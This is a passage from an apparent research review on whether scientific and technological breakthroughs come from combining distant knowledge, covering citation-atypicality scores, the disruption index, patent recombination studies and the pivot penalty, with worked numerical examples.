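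Most, but not all, studies using other measures also link unusual combinations to more citations. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) describes an analysis of 9.2 million interdisciplinary articles from 2000 to 2012, in which 69.9% of the interdisciplinary pairs were associated with higher citation impact for the articles that cited them. Statistically rare pairs of journals were associated with the largest gains. But a 2012 study by Azoulay and colleagues, which measured unusual pairs among the subject headings that librarians assign to medical papers, found that papers with more unusual pairs had fewer citations.

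### Surprising topics and surprising sources

Pairs of journals are a coarse guide to what a paper combines. Shi and Evans instead scored whole sets of items, separately for a paper's contents (its subject keywords) and its contexts (the journals it cites). Their data included 19.9 million biomedical papers and 541,448 physics papers. They built a model to predict which combinations the next year's papers would contain, and defined a paper's surprise as how improbable its combination was under that model.

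The model gives each keyword a popularity and a probability of belonging to each of several hidden topics. To predict how often a set of keywords will occur together, it multiplies their probabilities within each topic, adds the results across topics and multiplies the sum by the popularity of every keyword in the set. Suppose there are two topics. Keyword A belongs to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, B with 0.8 and 0.2, and C with 0.1 and 0.9. The pair A and B gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while A and C gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If all three are equally popular, the model predicts that A and B will occur together about four times as often as A and C, so a paper that combines A and C is more surprising. In biomedicine, the model could rank a real keyword combination above a random one about 98% of the time.

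Shi and Evans defined hits as the top 10% of papers from the same year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Those with the most surprising sets of cited journals were four times as likely, and those extreme in both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. These rates are not comparable with the much lower ones reported by Uzzi and colleagues, because Shi and Evans used a looser cut-off, which makes hits twice as common, and studied the extreme end of a scale rather than a broad category of papers.

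Surprise in a paper's cited journals and surprise in its keywords are almost uncorrelated. A paper that introduced a family of fluorescent dyes for detecting calcium in cells was in the 99th percentile for both and has more than 16,000 citations. A paper on software for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for its cited journals but only the 15th for its keywords. It became one of the fifteen most cited papers of all time because it provided a tool that many biologists needed.

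Papers that won Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine had more surprising keywords than average, but less surprising cited journals. Shi and Evans think this is because prizes come from disciplinary communities that undervalue work crossing their boundaries. Another possible explanation is that drawing on distant journals produces widely useful tools more often than major discoveries. It isn't clear from the data which explanation is right, but the strength of the case for distant combination depends on whether breakthroughs are defined by citations or prizes. The Nobel sample is also rough, since it treats each laureate's most cited paper from a list of candidates as the prize-winning one.

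### Teams and visitors from other fields

The study by Uzzi and colleagues also bears on whether one person must have all the knowledge a paper combines. About half of papers by three or more authors had unusual tails, compared with 39.8% of two-author papers and just over a third of single-author papers. The larger teams' papers had cores just as conventional as those of single-author papers. A natural explanation is that each member contributes a specialism, so the team covers more than any one member does. If so, a group can have breadth that its individual members lack, which the argument for linked specialist tools depends on.

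The evidence for that explanation is indirect. A reference list doesn't show which author supplied the unusual pair, and one widely read team member may have known both parts of it. More than a third of single authors also made an unusual combination, and their papers gained from it too. The percentages also pool all fields, so they partly reflect how common large teams are in fields where unusual pairs are common.

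Shi and Evans's data suggest that teams may depend on people with broad knowledge, and not only on combining specialists. They scored the mixture of fields in each author's career and across each team, and found that the two tend to rise together. Successful mixed teams usually include people with mixed careers, who may connect the others' knowledge. Comparing large teams with single authors therefore can't separate the value of having several specialists from the value of having someone who understands more than one field.

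Shi and Evans's measure of expeditions into a distant field was the best predictor of hits. It is the average distance between the journals where a paper's authors had published before and the journal where the new paper appeared. It predicted hits even when neither the authors' careers nor the team's makeup was unusual, and the link was stronger in physics than in biomedicine. This suggests that outsiders can succeed without a long record of working across fields. But publication records don't show how much of the new field the authors had learned before they wrote the paper, and the measure also includes researchers who have only just changed fields.

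### Slow recognition

Some unusual work takes years to attract citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 661,643 articles from 2001 and looked for pairs of cited journals that no paper in the database had cited together since 1980. They gave each new pair a difficulty between 0 and 1. The difficulty is close to 0 if papers usually cite the two journals alongside the same other journals, and 1 if the two share no co-cited journals. A paper's novelty is the sum of the difficulties of its new pairs, and 89% of papers scored zero. Although 96% of the new pairs crossed disciplines, fewer than 8% of all pairs that crossed disciplines were new.

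One of the novel papers explained how valproic acid works. Doctors had long prescribed the drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder without knowing what it acted on. Peter Klein and colleagues connected research on the drug with separate work on an enzyme that helps switch genes off. They proposed that the drug blocks the enzyme, and experiments confirmed it. Because other researchers knew that blocking this enzyme could stop cancer cells from multiplying, the discovery also prompted studies of valproic acid as a cancer drug. The paper cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The difficulties of the nine added up to 6.89, which put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

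Wang and colleagues call papers in that top 1% highly novel. Over fifteen years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations than comparable papers with no new pairs. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about 1.6%. Highly novel papers were also riskier. Their odds of landing in the top tenth rather than the middle 80% were 18% higher than those of papers with no new pairs, but their odds of landing in the bottom tenth rather than the middle were also 15% higher. The true risk is probably greater, because the study counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years, which excludes many combinations that led nowhere.

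When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the top 1% most cited. From the fourth year onwards, they were significantly more likely to be in that group, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a significant advantage. The eight-year count that Uzzi and colleagues used may therefore understate the eventual success of some unusual papers, and a count over two or three years would wrongly make highly novel papers look less successful than others.

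The extra citations came mainly from other fields. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the most cited outside their own field, but no significant advantage within it. For the first seven years, they were less likely than others to be among the most cited within their own field. A field's own specialists may therefore be poorly placed to recognise the value of a distant combination, even after someone has published it.

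Such resistance also complicates the comparison between unusual and ordinary papers. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues at an American medical school, in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel research proposals. Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. If unusual work has to be better than ordinary work to get funded and published, the unusual papers in a database will be better on average for that reason alone. Their higher hit rates would then partly reflect stricter selection, and would exaggerate how much a scientist could gain by adding an unusual combination to an ordinary project.

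Other kinds of novelty may not bring more citations. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the novelty claims in 15,322 articles from *Nature Communications*. Articles that claimed only new results had 43% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations than articles that claimed a new theory, a new method and new results together. The study covers one selective journal and relies on what authors say about their own work. It also doesn't measure how distant the combined knowledge was, so it doesn't contradict the link between unusual combinations and citations. But it suggests that highly cited papers are a poor sample of the most ambitious ones.

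## Whether unusual combinations mark breakthroughs or only well-cited papers

A paper can collect many citations without changing what scientists believe, so citation counts can't show whether breakthroughs combine distant knowledge. Several researchers have examined how atypicality relates to other measures of a breakthrough, such as Nobel Prizes, expert opinion, or whether later scientists tend to stop citing the older work. In most of these comparisons, combining distant knowledge looks less important than it does in the citation data, though these other measures are also imperfect.

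### What a reference list records

Atypicality scores are based on the assumption that the works a paper cites are the works that shaped it. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, describe interviews that cast doubt on this. Tahamtan and Bornmann had asked researchers who wrote landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, where their ideas came from. The researchers named practical problems, conversations with colleagues and exchanges with other disciplines. They had cited earlier literature mainly to place the idea within their field. The interviews covered one small field, but if its researchers are typical, a reference list can omit the distant source that mattered and include distant sources that contributed nothing.

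Bornmann and colleagues then checked the scores against expert opinion. They took 23,206 biomedical papers from F1000Prime, a service where experts recommend important papers and tag them with their reasons. The table shows the change in the expected number of each tag when a paper's atypicality, measured with a variant of Uzzi and colleagues' score, rises by one standard deviation.

| Expert's tag | Change |
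|---|---|
| Suggests a new drug target | +58.8% |
| Technical advance | +28.8% |
| Interesting hypothesis | +17.7% |
| New finding | +7.5% |
| Challenges established dogma | −10.4% |
| Confirms earlier work | −13.5% |
| Null or negative results | −19.9% |

Experts therefore tend to see something new in atypical papers, especially something useful, but they less often see a challenge to accepted belief. The atypicality score is also a poor guide to any single paper. By a standard measure of fit, atypicality and year of publication together explained less than 3% of the variation in drug-target tags and 0.33% of the variation in "new finding" tags. Because experts had already recommended every paper in the sample, the test can't show whether atypicality separates important papers from unimportant ones. Wang and colleagues' measure, which counts first-time pairs of journals, did worse, since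 papers that scored higher on it received slightly fewer "new finding" tags.

### Prize-winning physics

Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, identified breakthroughs by Nobel Prizes and the American Physical Society's lists of milestones. They studied 230,854 papers that the society published between 1985 and 2005, and picked out 61 that had contributed to a Nobel Prize or appeared on the lists. Because one journal can cover many topics, they measured distance between 846 subfield codes instead of between journals. The 61 papers had the same average atypicality as the whole sample. Sixteen were in the most atypical fifth, compared with about twelve expected by chance, and none was in the most atypical 1%. The Nobel-winning papers on cooling and trapping atoms with laser light drew on a narrow range of subfields.

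Atypicality also closely tracked established indicators of interdisciplinarity. Its correlation with the average distance between the subfields a paper cites was 0.91. The correlation was just as high after Fontana and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, so it comes from how the formulas work and not from anything particular to physics. They conclude that atypicality doesn't measure novelty. A reference list shows what knowledge a paper combines but not how the paper combines it, so they recommend looking for novelty in the paper's content.

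Their objection weakens the claim about novelty more than the claim about distant knowledge. The first premise of the argument for general AI concerns how far apart a breakthrough's sources are, and atypicality seems to measure roughly that. The more serious problem for the premise is that the landmark papers did not combine more distant subfields than ordinary papers did. However, the data contain only citations between the society's own papers, so they would not show that a physicist had drawn on biology, engineering or an article about radar. The result is good evidence that breakthroughs in physics don't depend on joining distant parts of physics, but it is little evidence about the role of ideas from outside physics.

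### A score for displacement

Another approach is to ask whether a paper replaced the work it built on. Funk and Owen-Smith devised the disruption index for this purpose in 2017, originally for patents. It sorts later papers into three groups. Some cite the new paper but none of its references (a), some cite both (b), and some cite only the references (c). The index is:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

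If 50 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and something on its reference list, and 30 cite only works on the list, then D is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.3. Suppose the authors had added a few more references. Ten of the 50 papers also cite one of the additions, so they now count among those that cite both, and another 40 papers cite an addition but not the new paper. D falls to (40 − 30) / 140 = 0.07, although the research and its reception are the same.

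The index can therefore fall just because a reference list is longer, and a single famous reference can have the same effect. Li and colleagues point out that D mostly reflects competition between a paper and its most-cited reference. In one of their examples, a 2019 study of bird migration has a D of 0.000051, and its most-cited reference is a well-known 1995 paper on statistical testing. Nearly all the papers that cite the statistics paper have nothing to do with birds, but they still count in group c. A scientist who borrows a famous tool from another field will therefore tend to score close to zero, even if she overturns a belief in her own field.

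A paper's D score can be a poor guide to whether it was a breakthrough. A 1972 paper that refined a standard method for identifying chemicals in lichens has a D of 0.31, in the top 1% of all papers. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA earned him a share of a Nobel Prize within five years. Its D is −0.47, in the bottom 1%, according to Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*.

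### Forty-one million papers

In the largest comparison of the two scores, Li and colleagues found that more atypical papers tend to be less disruptive. The December 2025 version of their study reports the same pattern within the sciences, social sciences and humanities, in every period, for teams of every size, and for papers with few or many citations. The most disruptive papers usually cite conventional pairs of journals from the core of their own field.

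Atypical papers may be less disruptive only because different kinds of scientist write the two kinds of paper. To test this, the researchers compared two versions of each of 2,461 works, such as a conference paper and a later journal article, on average 2.5 years apart. When the second version was more atypical, it tended to be less disruptive. The coefficient was −0.0009 per point of atypicality, so a rise of 25 points goes with a fall of about 0.02 in the disruption score, D. That is tiny on a scale from −1 to +1 but not negligible, because most papers score so close to zero that anything above 0.02 is in the most disruptive 5%.

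A greater difficulty is that authors often made their papers more atypical by adding references. In one pair, a conference paper on dislocations in materials had 11 references and the journal version had 47. As the numerical example shows, extra references can lower D without any change in the research. Comparing versions by the same scientists removes differences between people, but the two versions also report much the same ideas, so a fall in D may reflect changes in the reference list.

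Because citation habits could affect both scores, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure that doesn't use pairs of journals. They used language models to place 292 fields in a space according to meaning, then measured the greatest distance between any two fields that a paper cites. Disruption again fell as distance rose, with three different models. But adding a reference can only increase the greatest distance or leave it unchanged, so citation habits could still affect the result. Comparing papers with equally long reference lists would be more convincing.

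Their evidence from the text of papers is stronger. They took 136,831 papers with at least 500 citations and had a language model compare each paper's title and abstract with those of its most-cited reference. The most atypical papers were about 13 percentile points less similar to that reference than the least atypical ones. This suggests that atypical papers usually carry an influential idea into a new topic. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that highly novel papers gain their extra citations mainly outside their own field.

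Among papers with a positive D, the more disruptive ones were closer in topic to their most-cited reference, as one would expect if the two offered competing answers to the same question. But the papers with the lowest D were also close in topic to theirs, so closeness doesn't identify disruption.

Wu (2025), in *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, measured a different kind of distance and got a different result. He used the full text of 105,082 economics papers to estimate how far each one was from everything written before it. The more isolated papers tended to be more disruptive, while papers in areas that were changing quickly tended to get more citations. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a paper can cite ordinary sources and still reach an unusual result. Wu's result covers one discipline and shares the weaknesses of D, but it supports Fontana and colleagues'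 advice to look for novelty in what a paper contains. It doesn't support the idea that the sources must be far apart.

### Breakthroughs that experts named

Li and colleagues also examined papers that scientists themselves regard as breakthroughs. In a 2019 survey, 20 researchers from nine disciplines had nominated 190 papers, some for developing existing knowledge and others for disrupting it. The ten most frequently nominated disruptive papers have an average disruption score (D) of 0.58. One of them, Turing's 1936 paper, has a D of 0.71 but an atypicality score of −13.75, and scores below zero count as conventional. Four of the nine papers with a usable atypicality score were conventional. Li and colleagues conclude that disruption identifies breakthroughs better than atypicality does.

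The survey asked scientists for disruptive papers and gave examples of what the term meant, so its agreement with a disruption index is unsurprising. Asking the same scientists for papers that had united two fields would presumably have produced a different list.

A second list partly answers this objection. *Nature*'s editors chose ten landmark papers for the journal's 150th anniversary, without any instruction to favour disruption. Li and colleagues could match nine of them to their data, and all nine have a positive D. But famous papers have an advantage on this index. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which is on both lists, has 6,311 citations in the data, while its most-cited reference has 118. The paper's D is 0.96. Calculated against that reference alone, D would also be 0.96 even if all 118 papers citing the reference had also cited Watson and Crick. A high score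 here mainly shows that the paper became far better known than its sources.

The lists also support a link between atypicality and breakthroughs more than Li and colleagues suggest. Together they contain 17 different papers with atypicality scores, and eight of these, or 47%, are atypical. Among all papers, the share rose from nearly 20% in 1965 to over 50% in 2020. Since 16 of the 17 appeared before 2000, the landmark papers were probably atypical at least as often as ordinary papers of their time. Two exceed the threshold for the most atypical 1% of papers. One introduced the "small-world" model of networks and the other a way to make materials with regular tiny pores. Seventeen papers are too few to prove anything, and three of the eight atypical ones score only just above zero. The 17 papers suggest, as the prize-winning physics papers do, that many breakthroughs happen without distant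 combinations, but they don't show that breakthroughs generally lack them.

### Methods and theories

The kind of contribution a paper makes also affects its disruption score. Leahey, Lee and Funk (2023), whose work Li and colleagues summarise, studied 2,540 articles featured in a series of essays on "citation classics". Articles that introduced new methods were more disruptive than the baseline, and those that introduced new theories were less so. They think this is because people find more uses for a method than its inventors imagined, and the method rarely changes as it spreads.

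Li and colleagues found the same difference in a much larger sample. They used a language model to classify papers with more than 500 citations, and 48,626 of the papers classed as theories or methods had both scores. Methods had an average D of 0.032, compared with 0.013 for theories. Theories were more atypical, but only by about one percentile.

It is less clear how easily methods are themselves replaced. In the June 2025 version of their study, Li and colleagues said methods were harder to displace than theories, partly because the small-world model took three decades to replace an earlier social experiment. They reversed this claim in the December version, after finding that the most-cited theories change less from one decade to the next than the most-cited methods.

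Breakthroughs may begin within one field and still be linked to distant combinations because methods can move between fields. A new method can start as an improvement on an older one in the same field, which makes the original paper both conventional and disruptive. Scientists in other fields then adopt the method, and their papers combine distant knowledge. If this is common, many tools come from deep work in one field and spread when scientists combine them with knowledge from elsewhere. A tool specialized for one field might be enough to invent the method, but someone would still have to notice where else it applied.

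### The opposite result from 2022

Two of the three researchers who wrote the 2025 study had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2022, Lin and colleagues reported that 61% of highly atypical papers disrupted science, compared with 36% of conventional ones. They also found that a paper's D typically took ten years to settle. Watson and Crick's paper had a D of 0.2 in the year it was published, nearly 0.8 a decade later and 0.96 by 2018.

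Li and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to a difference in measurement. The 2022 study scored each paper by the median of its journal pairs, while the 2025 study used the 10th percentile. A paper with mostly conventional pairs and some unusual ones therefore counts as typical by the 2022 score and atypical by the 2025 score.

This difference may reconcile the results. A mixed paper brings an outside idea into an established literature, and later authors will probably keep citing that literature alongside it. Only 2.3% of papers in the 2022 study were unusual even by the median. These papers have no established literature behind them, so if they succeed, later authors may cite them alone. On this account, mixed papers extend a familiar subject, while papers made mostly of unfamiliar combinations occasionally start a new one.

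That can't be the whole explanation, however, because Lin and colleagues also compared the most and least disruptive papers of 1970 using the 10th percentile, and report that their conclusion held. The two studies also used different databases and sets of years. Neither relationship is strong enough to support a general law. In the 2022 study, the correlation between conventionality and disruption was −0.05, so one accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the other.

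### Extending ideas and overturning them

The first premise, that breakthroughs often join distant knowledge, holds up better for some kinds of breakthrough than for others. Distant combinations more often put an existing idea to a new use than overturn one. The experts' tags, the comparison of topics and the citations from other fields all support this, and none relies on the disruption index alone. The claim that distant combination prevents disruption is much weaker, because long reference lists and famous borrowed tools could produce much of the pattern.

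If "transformative" progress means new treatments, materials and instruments, extending known ideas into new areas may be most of what people want, and the strong link with new drug targets is encouraging. If it means replacing a field's basic assumptions, the evidence for valuing breadth is weaker. Scientists have often replaced such assumptions by working intensely on a central problem in their own field, and a specialist with good domain tools might do the same.

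Li and colleagues expect current AI to be better at extending knowledge than at replacing it, because language models learn which ideas usually occur together and predict likely continuations. OpenAI's geometry result is at least a partial exception, because it disproved a widely held conjecture.

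## Patent studies of distant combination

Patents record what an invention combines more directly than a paper's reference list does, because they carry technology codes, which Youn and colleagues used as countable components. Code 505/160 (class 505, subclass 160), for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. At the time of their study, the system had about 161,000 codes in 474 classes.

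Most patents introduce a new combination of codes, so newness alone can't identify a breakthrough. Distant combinations are less common. Youn and colleagues called a combination narrow if all its codes come from one class, and broad otherwise. Among patents with more than one code, about half were narrow before 1930 and about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, but the share has since returned to about half. Even a broad combination can draw mostly on one class. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different sources, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class.

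### A lower average and a wider spread

Lee Fleming, who worked with Olav Sorenson to apply landscape models to patents, also studied why the results of invention are so uncertain. In *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (2001), he measured an invention's usefulness by the citations it received from later patents. He examined how usefulness varied with the familiarity of the invention's components and of their combination.

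Kaplan and Vakili (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, set out his formulas. The familiarity of a subclass is the sum of e^(−t/5) over all earlier patents that used it, where t is the number of years between the earlier patent's application and that of the patent being scored. A patent from one year earlier adds 0.82, and one from ten years earlier adds 0.14. A patent's component score is the average over its subclasses. Its combination score uses the same sum but counts only earlier patents with the same combination of subclasses, so a first-time combination scores zero. These scores measure distance as rarity rather than as a gap between fields, since two subclasses of the same class can form an unfamiliar combination.

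Comparing the spread of citations between groups of patents is harder than it looks, because groups with a higher average usually vary more as well. Fleming used a negative binomial model, which in its usual form gives a patent with an expected count of μ citations this variance:

variance = μ + αμ²

A simple version estimates a single α for all patents. A dispersion model lets both α and the expected number of citations, μ, depend on a patent's features, so it can separate a change in expected citations from a change in the spread around them. If μ is 8, for instance, the variance is 14.4 when α is 0.1 and 40 when α is 0.5.

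Fleming found that experimenting with new components and new combinations led to less useful inventions on average. New combinations also varied more in usefulness, which increases the potential for both failure and breakthrough. Contrary to his prediction, reusing components had an uneven effect on variability and eventually increased it. The greater variability is therefore associated with unfamiliar combinations, which an inventor can make from thoroughly familiar components.

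### When a lower average is worth accepting

A hypothetical example shows how distant search can be worthwhile despite its lower average. Suppose the values of familiar inventions follow a normal distribution with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, while those of distant inventions follow one with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 6.

| | Familiar | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of one attempt | 10 | 8 |
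| Chance that one attempt exceeds 20 | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| Average value of the best of two | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| Average value of the best of three | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| Average value of the best of ten | 14.6 | 17.2 |

An inventor with only one attempt should stay with familiar knowledge, but one who can make three attempts and keep only the best should search for distant knowledge. The advantage of distant search grows with the number of attempts.

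This works only if a firm can make many attempts and recognise the winners. It takes an average of 44 distant attempts to get one result above 20, and a firm that can make only five has an 11% chance. If a firm made ten distant attempts and picked one at random, it would get an average value of 8, the same as from a single distant attempt. If its judgements had a correlation of 0.3 with true value, its pick from ten distant inventions would be worth 10.8 on average, less than the 11.4 it could expect from ten familiar ones. With ten candidates, distant search does better only when that correlation is above about 0.43. The slow recognition of highly novel papers within their own fields suggests that distant work may also be harder to judge.

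Patent values are more unequal than a normal distribution implies. The business school article *Many of the patents companies file are useless* (IESE, 2026) reports that the top 10% of patents produce 48% to 93% of all economic gains, depending on the industry. This makes the rare high-value patents more important. But a domain tool that tested candidates cheaply and ranked them well could meet both conditions without knowledge of other fields, if someone supplied the distant candidates.

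### Studies that find a higher average

Not every study finds that new combinations do worse on average. Arts and Veugelers (2015), in *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention*, examined 26 years of US biotechnology patents and found that new combinations of familiar components were more useful on average, more likely to be breakthroughs and less likely to fail. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) describes a 2016 study with a result in between, in which novel patents were more often highly cited but their citations also varied more.

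In *Exploring Uncharted Territory*, Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson (2020) counted a patent as an outlier if its set of subclasses differed from that of every existing patent by at least two. Of the 1.5 million US patents applied for between 1990 and 2000, 7.88% were outliers. These received 20.8 citations on average, compared with 17.0 for the rest. These averages are not adjusted for differences between the two groups, such as their mix of fields. For example, 13% of outliers were in miscellaneous chemistry, against 8% of other patents. A patent with many subclasses is also less likely to have a close match, whatever its subject.

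A patent's remote position does not prove that its inventor combined distant fields. Kneeland and colleagues interviewed inventors of nine of the most remote patents, and propose that people reach such positions in three ways: by following a long path of small steps, reasoning from scientific principles, or combining distant knowledge. A specialist could do the first two without leaving her field.

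Patent data leave out most failures because inventors seldom pay to patent something that doesn't work. This could explain part of the disagreement about averages. Suppose inventors in the hypothetical example patent only inventions worth at least 5. About 31% of distant attempts would then be missing from the data, but only 5% of familiar ones. The remaining distant inventions would average 11.1 and the familiar ones 10.3, so distant search would look better on average even though a typical distant attempt is worth less. Fleming's data also leave out unpatented failures, so the true penalty for unfamiliar combinations is probably larger than he estimated.

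A moderate amount of distance may work best. In *The two faces of inventions*, Keijl, Gilsing and colleagues (2016) studied US biopharmaceutical patents granted between 1976 and 2006 and found that inventions mixing local, adjacent and distant components had the highest technological impact. This resembles the success of papers that combine mostly conventional pairs of cited journals with a few unusual ones.

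### Patents that open new topics

Citations from later patents may show that an invention was useful, but not that its idea was new. Kaplan and Vakili separated the two in a study of 2,384 inventions involving buckminsterfullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, and the related carbon nanotubes. They sorted the language of the patents' abstracts into 100 topics using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Some topics concerned ways of making nanotubes, and others uses such as batteries, DNA detectors and reinforced golf balls. A patent counted as opening a topic if the topic had a weight of at least 0.2 in its abstract and the application was filed within the topic's first twelve months. The researchers chose the 0.2 threshold, which picked out 189 patents, because it best matched the judgements of three nanotechnology experts.

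The distance measure compares each patent's class with the classes of the earlier patents it cited. A cited patent has a distance of 0 if it has the same three-digit class, 0.33 if only the first two digits match, 0.66 if only the first digit matches, and 1 if none do. A patent whose four references have distances of 0, 0, 0.66 and 1 has an average distance of 0.42. A second measure, diversity, rises as the references spread over more classes.

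Patents that opened new topics drew on closer and less diverse knowledge than other patents did. Kaplan and Vakili argue that this is because people need deep knowledge of a field to notice its anomalies and see which of its assumptions to break. Li and colleagues cite this result to support their view that new ideas more often come from within a field.

Kaplan and Vakili also conclude that economic value, which they measure by citations, comes from broader combination as well as from novelty, but their evidence for this is weaker. They tested distance and diversity against the number of citations and the chance of being in the top 5%. All four direct links were positive, but only the one between distance and the number of citations was statistically significant. Broad combination also had a negative indirect effect, because it made a patent less likely to open a topic. With other features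 held at their averages, a patent that opened a topic had a 7.2% chance of reaching the top 5%, compared with 2.4% for other patents. The direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled out, so the total effect of broad combination on citations in this field was not distinguishable from zero.

The result about new topics depends on how well patent classes capture distance. A patent for putting nanotubes in a golf ball would have a distance of zero if it cited only earlier golf-ball patents from its own class, even though most people would consider the combination distant. Examiners assign classes to help them search for earlier inventions, and the classes matched the topics in the abstracts poorly, with an average correlation of 0.22. The method also favours ideas that caught on. Every topic contained at least nine patents, so a new idea that nobody followed up would probably not have formed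 one.

### How firms search and what investors pay for

The distance of a single patent may also depend on when in a project the firm filed it. *The Evolutionary Nature of Breakthrough Innovation* followed more than 2,500 firms over three decades. Firms that produced breakthroughs began by exploring unfamiliar technology and then increasingly exploited the knowledge they had built up. This differs from earlier research, which had generally linked breakthroughs to exploration and lesser inventions to exploitation. Strickland and Mourou followed a similar course, starting with an idea from radar and then working on lasers for years.

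This sequence might reconcile the firm-level result with Kaplan and Vakili's. If a firm files its most original patent late in the process, that patent may cite mainly nearby work, some of it the firm's own, even though the project started with distant knowledge. If this explanation is right, which neither study tests, distance matters most at the start, and deep knowledge of one area matters for most of the work that follows.

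Investors seem to undervalue distant combinations relative to their later influence. *What Is the Price of Spanning Domain Boundaries?* analysed more than 1.5 million patents owned by firms. Distant recombination was strongly associated with long-term technological impact outside the patent's own area, but it added less to the patent's market valuation than local recombination did. The gap was especially large when the combined areas had few existing connections. Two likely reasons are that investors find such inventions hard to evaluate and that firms struggle to keep the profits, which may go to companies in other industries.

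These results also cast doubt on citations as a measure of economic value. IESE describes research by Giacomo Marchesini and Giovanni Valentini, who found that only 9% of technological breakthroughs, judged by citations, were also economic breakthroughs, judged by the stock market's reaction. A 2002 Coca-Cola patent for carbonating drinks on demand received four citations in a decade, yet ranked in the top 1% of its technological class for economic value. Healthetech, a small company, filed a patent on wearable health monitors in 2000. The patent later drew hundreds of citations from companies including Apple and Garmin, but Healthetech earned little from it directly and let it lapse.

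If the market undervalues distant combinations, firms may make too few of them even when they have the necessary knowledge. An AI system that found more such combinations would not correct that undervaluation unless it also made them easier to evaluate or helped the firm that found them to profit.

### Inventions and exchanges outside the record

Patents miss many important inventions. *Inventions shaping technological trajectories* started from a set of major biotechnology inventions and found patents from 1976 to 2001 for only 55% of them, 117 in all. It then tested which indicators could pick out these patents from the 84,119 US biotechnology patents of the period. Indicators of an invention's nature and novelty, which are available from the start, did worse than indicators of its later impact and value. Researchers are still trying to judge inventions early. For example, *Learning and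 Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) tries to predict how later inventors will reuse a new pair of technology codes, based on the pair's first year.

Patents are also a poor record of how knowledge passes between researchers. Kaplan and Vakili cite ethnographic research on nanotechnology in which citations and joint authorship captured only part of this exchange. Researchers also shared knowledge by exchanging students and experimental materials between laboratories, commenting on each other's work, and meeting at workshops to solve problems. If a visiting student had contributed the knowledge from a distant field that went into an invention, the patent would not show it.

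## Who makes the distant connection

Papers and patents name the people who made them, whose earlier publications give some idea of what each one already knew. Researchers can use these records to study whether distant knowledge works best when one person has it or when it is spread across several people. Natural experiments are especially useful because events such as the launch of a games controller or the collapse of the Soviet Union changed what researchers could use for reasons unrelated to their talent.

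Under the strong form of premise 2, a connection needs one person who is already competent in both fields. If this is right, people with experience in several fields should do best, and specialists should gain little from outside knowledge even when they can easily get it.

### The cost of moving to another field

A scientist who wants to know two fields has to learn the second one, which takes longer as fields grow. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured how well researchers do when they move away from their earlier work. They compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the researcher's earlier papers cited. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the two lists of citation counts:

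pivot = 1 − (sum of products) / (length of old list × length of new list)

The sum of products is each journal's old count times its new count, added up across all the journals. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and her new paper cites B four times and C three times. The sum of products is 40 × 4 = 160, and the lengths are 50 and 5, so the pivot is 1 − 160/250 = 0.36. A paper that cites A and B in the old proportions scores 0, and one that cites neither scores 1.

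Impact fell steeply as the pivot grew. About 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with about 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents, the rate fell from about 8.0% to 3.8%. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

People may change direction because their earlier work was going badly, which would make pivots look worse than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied outside shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew researchers from many fields into one subject. Larger pivots again had less impact. A referee of an earlier version, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The timing concern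 is serious because Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers are recognized slowly.

The pivot penalty also seems to conflict with Shi and Evans's finding that expeditions into distant fields were the best predictor of hits, but the two measures differ. Researchers make an expedition when they publish in a journal distant from their field, and a pivot when they cite journals distant from the ones they usually cite. A physicist makes a long expedition but only a small pivot if she applies her usual methods to a biological problem, cites mainly the physics she knows and publishes in a biology journal. Both results would make sense if outsiders succeed when they use what they already know well and struggle when they work without it.

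Changing fields early in a career has drawbacks too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) followed applicants to PhD programmes and found that, among those who enrolled, a one-unit increase in the distance from their previous subject was associated with a 31% lower rate of graduating at any given time. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 3% to 51%. Students who had moved further published about as much early on as those who had moved less, and were cited about as often. There was no consistent sign that they produced more exceptional work to offset the added risk.

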